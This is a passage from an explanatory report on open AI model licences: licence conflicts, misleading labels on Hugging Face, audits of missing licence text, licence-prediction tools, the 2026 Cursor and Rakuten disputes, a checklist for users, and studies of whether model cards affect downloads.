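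Copyleft licences and responsible AI licences (RAILs) conflict in a similar way. The GPL, a copyleft licence, forbids adding restrictions for the next user, but a RAIL requires passing on its use restrictions. Someone who merges a GPL model with a RAIL model can use the result privately but can't share it without breaking one of the licences.

Lawyers tend to be more cautious than this scheme. Five licences that each require a separate notice do not conflict, but a lawyer may still advise against a product that has to display all five notices. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but chose the narrower definition of conflict because a program can apply it consistently to hundreds of thousands of models.

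The link from a dataset to a model is weaker. Suppose a university group trains a badger classifier on photographs under a non-commercial licence, starting from a base model under Apache 2.0, and releases the result under MIT. The Apache notice has to stay with the model. It is less clear whether the non-commercial condition applies, because the model file does not contain the photographs in readable form. If training needs no permission, the condition does not apply. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Jewitt and colleagues cite, an American court called AI training "exceedingly transformative" fair use, meaning use that needs no permission, but courts elsewhere may decide differently. The ecologist, who is doing unpaid research, has little to worry about either way. A consultant who sells wildlife surveys should ask the group before relying on the MIT label.

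### A small firm and a compressed copy

Suppose a twelve-person firm that makes booking software for hairdressers wants a model to draft replies to customers on an office computer. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, with 671 billion parameters, is far too big. But in January 2025 DeepSeek also released smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers, a method called distillation. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, takes up about 8.5 gigabytes when compressed to 8 bits per weight.

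A search brings up *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF*, a compressed copy from wsdsb111. Its 24-byte card contains only one metadata entry, "license: mit". If no other terms applied, the firm would only have to keep a notice.

The name is the firm's only clue to the lineage, and it leads to DeepSeek's own page. That page was also labelled "mit" when reach-vb proposed a small change to its metadata in *add library tag for better code snippets and tags*. To learn more, the firm has to read DeepSeek's model card, which Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, reproduces in its copy, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*. A table halfway down lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. In the licence section near the end, DeepSeek puts the weights under MIT but notes that this model comes from Llama and was "originally licensed under llama3.1 license". Chae and colleagues conclude that both sets of terms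 apply to the distilled models.

The firm can now list what it would owe at each link in the chain.

| Link | Maker | Licence | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 Community License | Follow the use policy; when passing the model on, include the licence and a notice and display "Built with Llama" |
| Training samples from R1 | DeepSeek | MIT, with explicit permission for distillation | None for the firm |
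| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | MIT | Keep the notice and licence text |
| Compressed copy | wsdsb111 | Labelled "mit" | Nothing new |

Meta requires every distributed copy to include a text file called "Notice", whose fixed wording names the licence and Meta's copyright. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 have the same requirement, with the version number changed.

The MIT licence does not forbid these duties, so the firm can follow both licences. Where MIT permits a use that Meta's policy forbids, the firm is still bound by Meta's policy. The 700-million-user limit is irrelevant to a company of twelve people.

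What the firm has to do therefore depends on how it uses the model:

- If its staff use the model in the office to draft replies, the firm has to keep to Meta's use policy and the law. It owes no notices because it is not passing anything on.
- If it builds the model into the booking software, it needs to include Meta's licence, the notice file and the MIT text, and display "Built with Llama" on its website or in the product's documentation.
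- If it trains the model further and distributes the result, Meta's licence also requires the new model's name to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek's own name for the model doesn't appear to meet this condition.

NVIDIA, which offers the same model as a ready-to-run package, reads the terms the same way. Its page lists both the MIT and the Llama 3.1 licence and displays "Built with Llama". It adds NVIDIA's own terms, so a firm that chose this package would have another document to read.

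The firm may go ahead, then, but it should start from a better-documented copy. The Unsloth page is labelled "llama3.1", includes the full card and links to the company's compressed versions. Jam and Tea Studios' copy, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-FP8-Dynamic*, was labelled "llama3", and MLX Community's copy, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-8bit*, showed no licence in early 2025. A firm that trusted "mit" would ship its software without Meta's notice, and one that trusted "llama3" would wrongly believe that it could not use the output to improve another language model.

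The card also lists an alternative with fewer licence conditions. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of similar size, from an Alibaba model released under Apache 2.0. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 92.8 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 89.1 for the Llama version, and 49.1 compared with 49.0 on difficult science questions. The Llama version was slightly better at programming (39.6 compared with 37.6). None of these tests involves writing to a hairdresser's customers, so the firm would have to try both models on its own correspondence. If they do equally well, the firm can choose the Qwen version and avoid the notice file, the "Built with Llama" line and Meta's use policy.

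### Use policies, and why Apache 2.0 leaves no room for them

An acceptable use policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses. Much of a typical policy covers fraud, harassment and other things the law already forbids. The rest varies by developer. In the comparison by Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's own licence, which it applies to some of its other models, also restricts military uses and automated decisions. Alibaba's policy for Qwen restricts high-risk uses and has rules to protect minors.

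KIberblick reports that Amazon's policy for Ergo, for example, requires human supervision, testing and a notice to the people using the system wherever the model's output feeds into decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, so an employer who builds a tool for such a use carries the risk alone.

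Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 106 (21.2%) had a use policy. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom licence. Meta's licence, for example, incorporates the policy by reference, so breaking the policy breaks the licence. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy linked from the model card. By contrast, 307 models (61.4%) had a permissive licence, mostly Apache 2.0 (223) or MIT (63).

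Alibaba has a use policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues left Qwen out of their count because the policy is on a separate website and neither the licence nor the model cards mention it. If Qwen's 96 models were included, the share of models with a policy would be about 40%, but the share whose users are likely to know about a policy is much closer to 21%.

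Chae and colleagues argue that Alibaba's policy has little legal force over someone who has downloaded a Qwen model, mainly because of the model's licence. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone a broad right to use, alter and share the work. Section 4 lists the conditions for passing it on, and none concerns how people use it. Alibaba has therefore already permitted the uses that its policy forbids.

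They support this with a clause in Section 9 under which users need not accept the licence. They probably confused Apache 2.0 with the GPL, because Section 9 of the GPL covers acceptance, while Section 9 of Apache 2.0 covers offering warranties. The main argument doesn't depend on this clause. But Section 4 also lets people who alter a work put their own terms on the altered version. A company could therefore train a Qwen model further and release the result with a use policy in its licence. The policy would bind users of the new model but wouldn't change the terms of the original.

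A policy outside the licence could still bind people as a separate contract, but only if they agree to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms behind a link if the user had no real notice of them. A clinician who downloads Qwen through LM Studio may never visit Alibaba's website. The policy's penalties, which include warnings and removal, also seem better suited to an online service, because Alibaba can close an account but can't remove a model from a hospital's computer.

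### Should a licence restrict what people do?

Supporters of open source and supporters of use restrictions disagree about whether such rules belong in a licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, does not approve licences that exclude a field of activity, such as business or genetic research. Under this rule, neither Meta's licence nor Amazon's nor any RAIL counts as open source, even if the model is announced as such.

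One argument for the rule is practical. People can combine hundreds of open source components without asking a lawyer about each one, because the licences don't limit what the components are used for. Use restrictions would accumulate as models are built on other models, and each developer words them differently. Some also object in principle to a private company deciding which lawful activities others may pursue. Klyman (2024) considers such restrictions defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct they prohibit is illegitimate.

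Those who favour restrictions reply that a model differs from an ordinary software component because the same file can write legitimate letters or fraudulent ones in bulk. Developers cannot recall weights after releasing them or monitor how people use them. A restrictive licence at least makes misuse a breach, which gives a platform a reason to remove a harmful copy. Chae and colleagues want the licence to include a use policy, and list other ways to put that policy into effect, such as requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading. New families of licences for models also exist, including the *ModelGo License* from NUS in Singapore.

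Licences differ on whether users may remove a model's safeguards to make an "uncensored" version. KIberblick found copies of Ergo without its safeguards on Hugging Face a day after the release. Amazon's licence forbids deliberately bypassing the safeguards, so Amazon has grounds to ask for the copies to be taken down. Someone who removes the safeguards from a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 is acting within the licence.

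The disagreement over licence restrictions is largely about who would change their behaviour. A fraudster who ignores the criminal law is unlikely to obey a licence. Hospitals and firms with a legal department are the most likely to comply, but a vague clause can lead them to give up harmless uses. For example, a cautious hospital may decide that a ban on medical advice covers summarising a patient's letter. Restrictions may still help with people who mean well but have not thought about the risk, such as an employer planning to sort job applications automatically. Chae and colleagues list the effect of such policies on misuse as an open question and suggest comparing misuse rates between models with and without them. Until someone does this, the benefit is plausible but unproven, though users certainly have to spend effort reading and interpreting the clauses.

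### What the law has not settled

Open source licences are essentially copyright licences, so a copyright holder can act against someone who breaks the conditions, even if that person never signed or clicked anything. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had released software for controlling model trains under an open source licence, and a company used parts of it without following the conditions. An American appeals court held that this could be copyright infringement.

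It is unclear whether the same applies to weights. Copyright protects works by human authors, but an automatic process produces the numbers in a trained model. No court has settled the question, and Chae and colleagues, citing the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2025), consider protection unlikely. If they are right, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. NVIDIA seems to have prepared for this, since under its licence anyone who uses the model agrees to the terms by doing so. If the booking firm had taken the copy labelled "mit", it could argue that it never agreed to Meta's terms because it never saw them.

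It is also unclear what counts as a derived work. DeepSeek altered Llama's weights directly, so its distilled model clearly builds on Meta's work. But a developer could instead train a new model from scratch on text generated by Llama. That model would contain none of Meta's weights, and courts have not decided whether it would still count as derived from Llama.

A licence for weights covers only the rights that the developer holds. If a model was trained on photographs or books without permission, the owners of those works may still make a claim, and the model's MIT or Apache licence is no defence against that claim. It can also be unclear which country's law applies. Amazon's licence for Ergo specifies no governing law or court, according to KIberblick, although it names a Luxembourg company as the contracting party for European users.

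A small firm can't settle whether the licence terms on model weights are enforceable, and it seldom needs to. Keeping a notice file and displaying "Built with Llama" takes an hour and costs far less than a lawyer's opinion on whether Meta could enforce those requirements. The uncertainty matters more when a term forbids something the firm's business depends on. Choosing a model with different terms is then safer than counting on the weights having no copyright.

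## Can the licence label on a model page be trusted?

The booking firm in the last section found a compressed model labelled "mit" that was also subject to Meta's terms. James Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada have tried to measure how common such gaps are. In three audits since 2025, they traced licences from training data to models, and from models to the programs that use them. Their percentages are alarming, but some depend on readings of the law that lawyers could dispute.

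### From models to the programs that use them

For the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face as of 22 April that year. To find projects that use a model, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for each one's full name, such as microsoft/codebert-base. They kept only Python files whose code loads the model, excluding those that just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 projects for the main result. They took each model's licence from its label and ran a scanner called ScanCode over each project's licence and notice files.

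The team could identify both licences for 362,424 pairs of a model and a project. In 128,568 pairs (35.5%), the licences conflicted under the team's rules. About 97% of these conflicts were between a model with restrictive terms and a project with a permissive licence. Licences written for machine learning, such as Meta's or the responsible AI licences, carried over into the project in only 0.4% of cases.

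Most of the 35.5% conflict rate comes from one rule. Jewitt and colleagues hold that a program using a model under a machine-learning licence must include that licence's terms, even if the program's own code has a different licence. Permissively licensed projects that use such models account for 109,214 of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. When the team applied two older sets of rules to the same pairs, the European Commission's licensing tool flagged 3.2% and the rules from an earlier study flagged 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues correctly reply that the older rules were written for ordinary software and miss the newer licences, but this means the 35.5% figure depends on whether they have interpreted those licences correctly.

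The search also left out private company software, programs in other languages, models with few likes, and notebooks, the form of code a scientist with some programming experience is most likely to use. In the 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues estimated that including notebooks would have added about 28% more projects.

### Labels with no licence text behind them

Permissive licences require that their text and copyright notice be kept, which is hard to do if the original never included them. The 2026 audit checked whether they were included.

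The team began with every model on the platform in August 2025 and dropped those with no likes, except ancestors of the remaining ones. They then required a declared training dataset, either the model's own or an ancestor's, and a Python project on GitHub that loads the model and has at least one star. This gave 124,278 complete chains from dataset to model to application. They kept the 28,724 chains in which all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD 3-Clause label. The 4,077 models in these chains are about 0.2% of the platform. Requiring a declared dataset narrows the sample sharply, since only 7.1% of all models have one listed, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse licensed.

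An item passed if its files contained at least 90% of the licence text and a copyright notice.

| Items with a permissive label | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. The search looked only at files with likely names, such as LICENSE, NOTICE and README, but this can't explain the result, because the team also scanned every file of 364 models and found only 8 where the quicker search had missed the licence completely.

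Large organisations did no better. Of 462 permissively labelled items from the 15 verified organisations with the most followers, 7 had both the licence text and the notice. The platform's design probably explains much of this. GitHub users expect a licence file beside the code, but Hugging Face's *Licenses* says uploaders can name the licence in the card's metadata, and most do only that.

The audit also examined applications that use the few models with both elements. The model's copyright notice reappeared in 121 of 2,104 model-application pairs, or 5.75%. An application that uses several of these models counts once for each. The comparison ignored punctuation and capitals but otherwise required the exact notice, so an application that thanked the developer in its own words did not count as a match.

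### Is a bare label a permission?

Jewitt and colleagues argue that a licence label only points to the licence text, which contains the permission and its conditions. Without the text, they say, the scope of the permission becomes ambiguous, and default copyright may apply to reuse. They add that they are not lawyers.

There is a good case for relying on the licence label. Hugging Face describes the licence field as a way for uploaders to tell others which permissions they want to give. The platform's guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, define the field as indicating "the license under which the model is released". The label "apache-2.0" also identifies one exact text, which anyone can read online, and Apache's own instructions tell developers to attach a short notice that links to it. A developer who published a model under that label and then sued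 someone for relying on it would probably struggle in court, because judges can infer permission from what a rights holder has done.

The missing notice is also a smaller problem than it looks. Apache 2.0 only requires people to retain notices that are in the original. The MIT licence, as in DeepSeek's *MIT License*, requires "the above copyright notice" in every copy, but if the developer never wrote one, a careful user can include the standard text with the developer's name and a link to the page. In most cases the uploader made the omission, and the 95.8% figure does not mean that people are using that share of permissively labelled models illegally.

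A label is much weaker evidence when it doesn't identify a single licence text, as with "cc", "gpl" and "bsd", which each cover several licences with different terms. It is also weaker if the uploader may not have meant it, as with Demucs, a model that separates a song into its instruments. Its developer wrote in 2022 and 2023 that the weights were for research and that the MIT licence didn't cover them. In July 2026 the weights appeared on Hugging Face under the label "mit". On the model's discussion board, omer3211, who runs a small paid tool that uses Demucs, asked whether the developer had changed his mind or the export software had filled in the label by default, since the label alone didn't show which.

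A third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes an even weaker label. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, was labelled MIT, but no author had agreed to this, so the label gave no valid permission to use the books.

Of the 232,270 chains in this audit, 62.3% include at least one item with no declared licence. The audit's main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 GitHub applications use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

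The 62.3% is less serious than it looks, for two reasons. The team counted the label "other" as no licence, though developers such as Amazon choose it because they have written their own terms. And an unlicensed dataset undermines a model's licence only if training on the data needed permission, which courts have not settled. The more useful finding is that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases where a licensed model descends from an unlicensed dataset. One of them, the image collection ImageNet-1K, has 243 of the models descending from it. Clear terms for a few dozen datasets would therefore remove a large part of the uncertainty.

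### Does a program that fetches a model pass it on?

Most of the applications in these audits probably contain a model's name and a line of code that downloads its weights from Hugging Face when someone runs the program, rather than the weights themselves. The audits found the applications by searching for those names. GitHub blocks ordinary files over 100 megabytes, so few projects could hold the weights of a large language model.

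Jewitt and colleagues still treat the missing notices as broken obligations. They compare a model to a software library that a program depends on, and point out that courts have enforced open source licence conditions. They could also argue that the developer chose the model and built the product around it. Meta's Llama licence covers any product or service that "contains" the model, and a customer who installs an app would hardly care when the weights arrived.

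But the condition in the MIT licence applies to "all copies or substantial portions" of the work, and a program that only names a model contains neither. DeepSeek's own model licence, reproduced in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, requires that third parties who receive the model also get a copy of the licence, but when a program only names the model, they receive it from Hugging Face. The rulings and lawsuits that Jewitt and colleagues cite, including *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concern companies that distributed the software itself, so none covers a program that only names a model.

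Under MIT and Apache 2.0, therefore, naming a model is very unlikely to count as redistribution, and most of the 5.75% are not breaches. The answer changes if the developer packs the weights into an installer or a phone app, and it may change if a service runs the model on its own servers. MindStudio, a software vendor, calls the hosted case a grey area on its blog, and the answer depends on the licence's wording. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, for example, expressly counts access over the web as distribution.

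Even when nobody has broken a licence, users can miss restrictions that apply to them. A non-commercial condition or a list of forbidden uses applies to the person who runs the model, but that person may see only the application's licence. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of ai-gradio, which declares no licence of its own and can load SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model whose licence forbids commercial use. A shop owner who installs ai-gradio gets no warning of this unless she looks up the model.

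The third audit suggests that such warnings disappear at different points. Machine-learning licences survived 55.8% of steps from a dataset to a model but only 4.2% of steps from a model to an application. The 4.2% is higher than the 0.4% in the 2025 audit, but the samples differ, so the difference is not evidence that developers have become more careful.

### Guessing the missing licences

Many models have no licence label. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models from January 2025 and found that 128,157 had a declared licence and 188,976 did not. They built a program, SemFin, to predict what was missing.

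SemFin predicts a model's licence from the tags on its page and the names, but not the values, of the settings in its configuration file. It is trained on models with a declared licence and chooses among ten common licences and "other". Ajibode and colleagues first removed any word that gave the answer away, such as the name of a licence. SemFin gives rare words more weight than common ones, then classifies the model with LightGBM, a method that combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It presumably works because settings and tags reveal a model's family, and members of a family tend to have the same licence.

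SemFin correctly predicted the declared licence for 74.2% of 16,579 models it had not seen. The best older method, a vote among a model's relatives, was right 67.6% of the time when it could give an answer. These scores are less impressive because someone who always guessed Apache 2.0 would probably be right more than half the time. Apache 2.0 has about two and a half times as many projects on Hugging Face as MIT, the next most common licence, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). In the lineages with declared licences that Ajibode and colleagues traced, 59% were Apache 2.0 throughout.

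SemFin does worse on rare licences. In tests during development it was right for 78.6% of models, but its average accuracy across the eleven categories, counting each equally, was 57.3%. Rare licences often have unusual terms, so the program is weakest where a mistake could do the most harm. If its 74.2% accuracy in the final test held for all the unlabelled models, about 49,000 predictions would be wrong. The true number may be higher, because every model in that test had all five of the metadata fields that SemFin predicts, and models with empty fields may be less typical.

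Filling in the predictions raised the share of licence sequences containing a conflict only from 34.8% to 36.8%. These percentages count each distinct sequence once, so they are not the share of models with a conflict. A sequence that occurs once weighs as much as plain Apache 2.0, which covers 48,494 models.

SemFin only estimates which licence people who upload similar models usually choose, so even a more accurate prediction would not give anyone permission to reuse a model. The uploader may have left the licence field empty out of carelessness, because a base model's terms were unclear, or because they didn't want anyone to reuse the work. A firm that relied on a prediction could not show a court that anyone had agreed to the reuse. Ajibode and colleagues suggest showing the prediction to uploaders as they publish a model. This is a better use of it, because an uploader who confirms the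 prediction grants a real licence.

### Two disputes from 2026

In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, an AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Less than a day later, a developer noticed the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the service's replies. It pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, Moonshot first raised concerns about a possible breach of its licence.

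The licence is a "modified MIT". The modification requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, according to a customer who quoted it on Cursor's forum in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Cursor's reported revenue was above the limit, and its interface didn't mention Kimi. Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement, so there was no finding of breach.

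A short licence label can hide important terms. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, the entry for the licence Moonshot wrote for an earlier Kimi model, classifies the licence as "Permissive". That description is fair for nearly every user but wrong for a large company.

The other dispute concerns Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, which released Rakuten AI 3.0 in the same month. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that developers had found "deepseek_v3" as the model type in the configuration file, with dimensions that match DeepSeek's V3 model. Rakuten lists its model at 671 billion parameters, the same size as V3. KOCPC also reported that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's MIT licence file and added a notice file only after criticism. This is one site's account, so it needs more caution than the Cursor story.

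Rakuten's licence obligations depend on which version of DeepSeek's V3 it started from. In the original release, only the code was under MIT, while the weights had DeepSeek's own licence with use restrictions, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum explained in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek put a later version of V3 entirely under MIT. If Rakuten used that one, restoring a copyright notice and the licence text would be enough to comply. Hugging Face's terms of service, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also forbid removing references to an open source licence.

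In both cases outsiders identified the base model from technical traces. A non-specialist would not have found an identifier in a server's replies, but anyone can open a configuration file on a model's page and read the "model_type" line.

### A ten-minute check

A visitor can find most of the problems described above without reading code:

1. Look at the account name before the slash and the "Model tree" box. If the model is a copy or was made from another one, open the base model's page as well, and continue until a page names no earlier model.
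2. Open "Files and versions" and look for files called LICENSE, LICENSE-MODEL, NOTICE or USE_POLICY. If there are none, search the model card for the word "license". Compare what you find with the label.
3. Search the licence text for "commercial", "revenue", "users", "distribute" and "display". Gupta's guide explains the terms of the most popular licences.
4. Click on the datasets named on the page and note any that are non-commercial or have no licence.
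5. Search the "Community" tab for "license". If the label and the text disagree, ask there which one applies.
6. Save the page and the licence text, with the date and the version code from the file list. The developer may change the label later.

The second step would have caught an error in early 2025. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V3*, a copy of the original release, had the label "mit", but its files included a separate LICENSE-MODEL. Sometimes the label is missing. In cfahlgren1's *Tag Model as MIT license*, a Hugging Face employee proposed adding an MIT label to a page to match the licence file already there, and the owner accepted. The fifth step would lead a musician to the question about Demucs.

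For private use, or use inside an organisation, a clear label from the original developer is normally enough if nothing in the model's files or in the models it derives from contradicts it. A missing licence file is no reason to reject a model that its own developer has labelled MIT or Apache 2.0. If two sets of terms disagree, it is safest to ask the developer and follow the stricter terms until they reply. If there is no label or licence text anywhere, the user has to ask the developer or use another model. For the ecologist in the badger example, switching models is usually quicker.

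A lawyer is worth the fee when the answer affects the business, such as when a firm ships the weights inside a product it sells, has revenue near a limit in the licence, or depends on a use that the label allows but the developer's earlier statements forbid. A firm should also consult a lawyer before promising a customer in a contract that it holds all the necessary rights, and as soon as a rights holder complains. A clinician should ask the hospital's legal department before the tool goes into use, particularly if a use policy mentions medical advice. A lawyer will first want to see the files saved in the last step.

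## Does documentation change which models people choose and how they use them?

The ten-minute check helps only if people change their plans when a page fails it. People who call for better model cards similarly assume that a fuller card leads users to choose a more suitable model and use it more carefully. Few researchers have tested this. Most have counted downloads, which Hugging Face publishes for every model, but these counts are weak evidence of what people do with a model after downloading it.

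### An experiment with 42 model cards

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Hugging Face, added cards to 42 models and tracked their downloads. All 42 were from 2021 or 2022, ranked among the 5,000 most-downloaded models, and until then had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote the new cards. Each took about 40 minutes to write, and they averaged 597 words, three times the platform's average at the time.

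The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. To allow for changes in downloads unrelated to the cards, such as those caused by holidays, the team drew 92 comparison models at random from those that met the same conditions.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that got new cards. Here is an example with invented numbers:

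| Invented weekly downloads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with new cards | 1,000 | 1,150 | +15% |
| Comparison models | 2,000 | 2,100 | +5% |

The models with new cards gained 15%, but they would probably have gained 5% anyway, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Liang and colleagues write the same calculation as an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

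Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the new cards were uploaded, so a small model counts as much as a huge one. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a card and 0 for the others. "After" is 1 for weeks following the upload and 0 for earlier weeks.

With the invented numbers, β₀ is 1, the comparison group's starting level. β₁, the gap between the groups at the start, is 0 because the division sets both at 1. β₂ is 0.05, the rise both groups share, and β₃ is 0.10, the extra rise in models with new cards. The calculation is sound only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new cards.

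The two batches gave very different results. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Batch | New cards | Change in models with new cards | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | Not significant (p = 0.30) |

The new cards made no visible difference in the first batch. In the second, models with new cards did much better than the comparison models, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time (p = 0.01). The average increase across all 42 models was about 12%.

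Liang and colleagues suggest that the first batch was held back because fewer people were looking for models around Thanksgiving, on 24 November. But the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving. The intervals for the two batches don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The second interval is also five times as wide as the first, which suggests that downloads rose steeply for a few models in that batch and hardly changed for others. A single company that added one of the models to an automated system and downloaded it again every night could cause a jump like that, with or without a new card.

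Caution is also warranted because Liang and colleagues do not describe choosing at random which models got a card, and they call for larger randomised studies. A new card may also attract visitors who never read it. Its header can add a task or language label that puts the model into filtered search results, and uploading it changes the page's last-updated date, which some visitors sort by. Liang and colleagues describe the result in their summary as a moderate correlation, which seems about right.

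More downloads would not necessarily mean better choices, either. A card that plainly stated a model's limits should turn some people away, and in this experiment the lost downloads would have looked like a failure.

### Do popular models have better cards?

Chae and colleagues examined whether more popular models have fuller governance documentation. For the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, they plotted downloads against the number of safety and governance keywords on each model's card and fitted several kinds of line and curve. None explained more than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² ≤ 0.01). Popular models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI had some of the sparsest cards and some of the fullest. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand is not producing better governance documentation.

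This is compatible with the experiment, even if the 29% is real. Downloads within the top 500 vary so much that if a new card lifted a model from 2 million to 2.6 million, the gain would be invisible on a chart where other models have 50 or 100 million. All but two of the 500 already had a card, so the list contains almost no models like the 42 that Liang and colleagues started with.

The two studies also measured different things. Liang and colleagues added whole cards, including instructions and descriptions, any of which might attract users. Chae and colleagues counted only governance terms, using the broad keyword lists described earlier, and such a crude count pushes R² towards zero. If each developer writes a similar safety section for all its models, as the gap between Meta's cards and Alibaba's suggests, the count will have little relation to popularity within a family.

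Across a wider range of models, the more popular ones do tend to have longer model cards. *Learning From the Best* took 66,909 models that were at least six months old and had two or more likes, and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card length was 451 words for the popular models and 234 for the others. The two groups still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 65% of the time.

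Kadasi and colleagues found a stronger link among their 500 sentiment models, with a correlation of 0.62 between a model's download rank and the share of the template that its card fully covered. Their sample ranged from heavily used models to ones that hardly anybody had downloaded, so downloads varied more than they do in the top 500. People assessed the cards instead of relying on keyword searches.

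Kadasi and colleagues point out that a good card may attract users, or a model's popularity may give its maintainers a reason to write one. Well-known organisations also have staff to write cards and a reputation that attracts users, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody read the cards. *Learning From the Best* does not fully control for reputation, and its recommendations to developers are explicitly not causal claims.

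In *Learning From the Best*, the card features associated with popularity were mostly material for engineers, such as code examples and links to papers and GitHub. The analysis did not measure sections on limits or intended use. The team also read 18 popular cards by hand and found code on 17 and something about intended use, limits, risks or misuse on 12. But they read no unpopular cards for comparison, so this doesn't show whether such sections are linked to popularity.

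Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, sampled models at regular intervals from a list of all the platform's models sorted by downloads. Among the 16 that had a model card, they saw no relation between downloads and how elaborate the card's headings were. This is very weak evidence, because one of the 16 had 148.6 million downloads and the rest had 102 or fewer.

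### What developers say they do

Download counts don't show why people choose a model, so Ajibode and colleagues ran a survey. In April and May 2026 they emailed 697 people who had published language models on Hugging Face and about 1,800 whose GitHub code loads one. Fifty publishers and 95 reusers answered, or roughly 7% and 5%. Nearly half of the invitations went unopened. About two thirds of the reusers came from a second round of emails to people active in the previous six months. People annoyed by bad documentation may be more likely to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it, so the answers could overstate how much documentation matters.

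One question asked how important various kinds of information are when choosing a model. The table shows the share who called each one critical.

| Information | Reusers | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Documentation | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Licence | 34.7% | 48.8% |
| Benchmark results | 26.4% | 22.0% |
| Base model | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| Example code | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Download figures | 13.9% | 22.0% |
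| Likes | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Among reusers, documentation came a close second to size. The percentages fit a total of 72 answers, which would mean 29 people gave size the top rating and 27 gave it to documentation. When Ajibode and colleagues also counted milder ratings, such as "very important", documentation came out slightly ahead.

Few reusers called download figures critical, although people commonly sort search results by downloads. Developers may use downloads to make a shortlist and then read the cards of the models on it, or they may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because nobody watched the respondents choose.

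Some of the reusers may not reach the model card until late in their search. About 42% start on Hugging Face, 8% with a search engine and 7% by asking an AI chatbot.

The reusers also picked their three main worries about reusing models. The most common was performance that falls short of the developer's claims (42.1%), followed by incomplete or unclear documentation (31.6%), results that they cannot reproduce (25.3%) and breaking a licence (23.2%). Only 18% of publishers chose documentation. The reusers' top worry is reasonable, because the scores on sentiment models' cards were poor predictors of results on other text.

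Reusers said that when information is missing, they look for it on GitHub or in papers, ask other users, run small tests, or give up and choose another model. One wrote that if doubts remain, "I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". This comment is the most direct evidence that documentation affects how people use a model as well as which one they pick. It is only a stated intention, though, and developers with a deadline may lower their standards.

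Of the reusers who rated how easy it is to choose a model, 40% found it easy, 8.6% found it hard, and the rest were neutral. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the ease to good workarounds rather than adequate documentation. They may be right, but some of these reusers may have low expectations or always use the same few well-known models.

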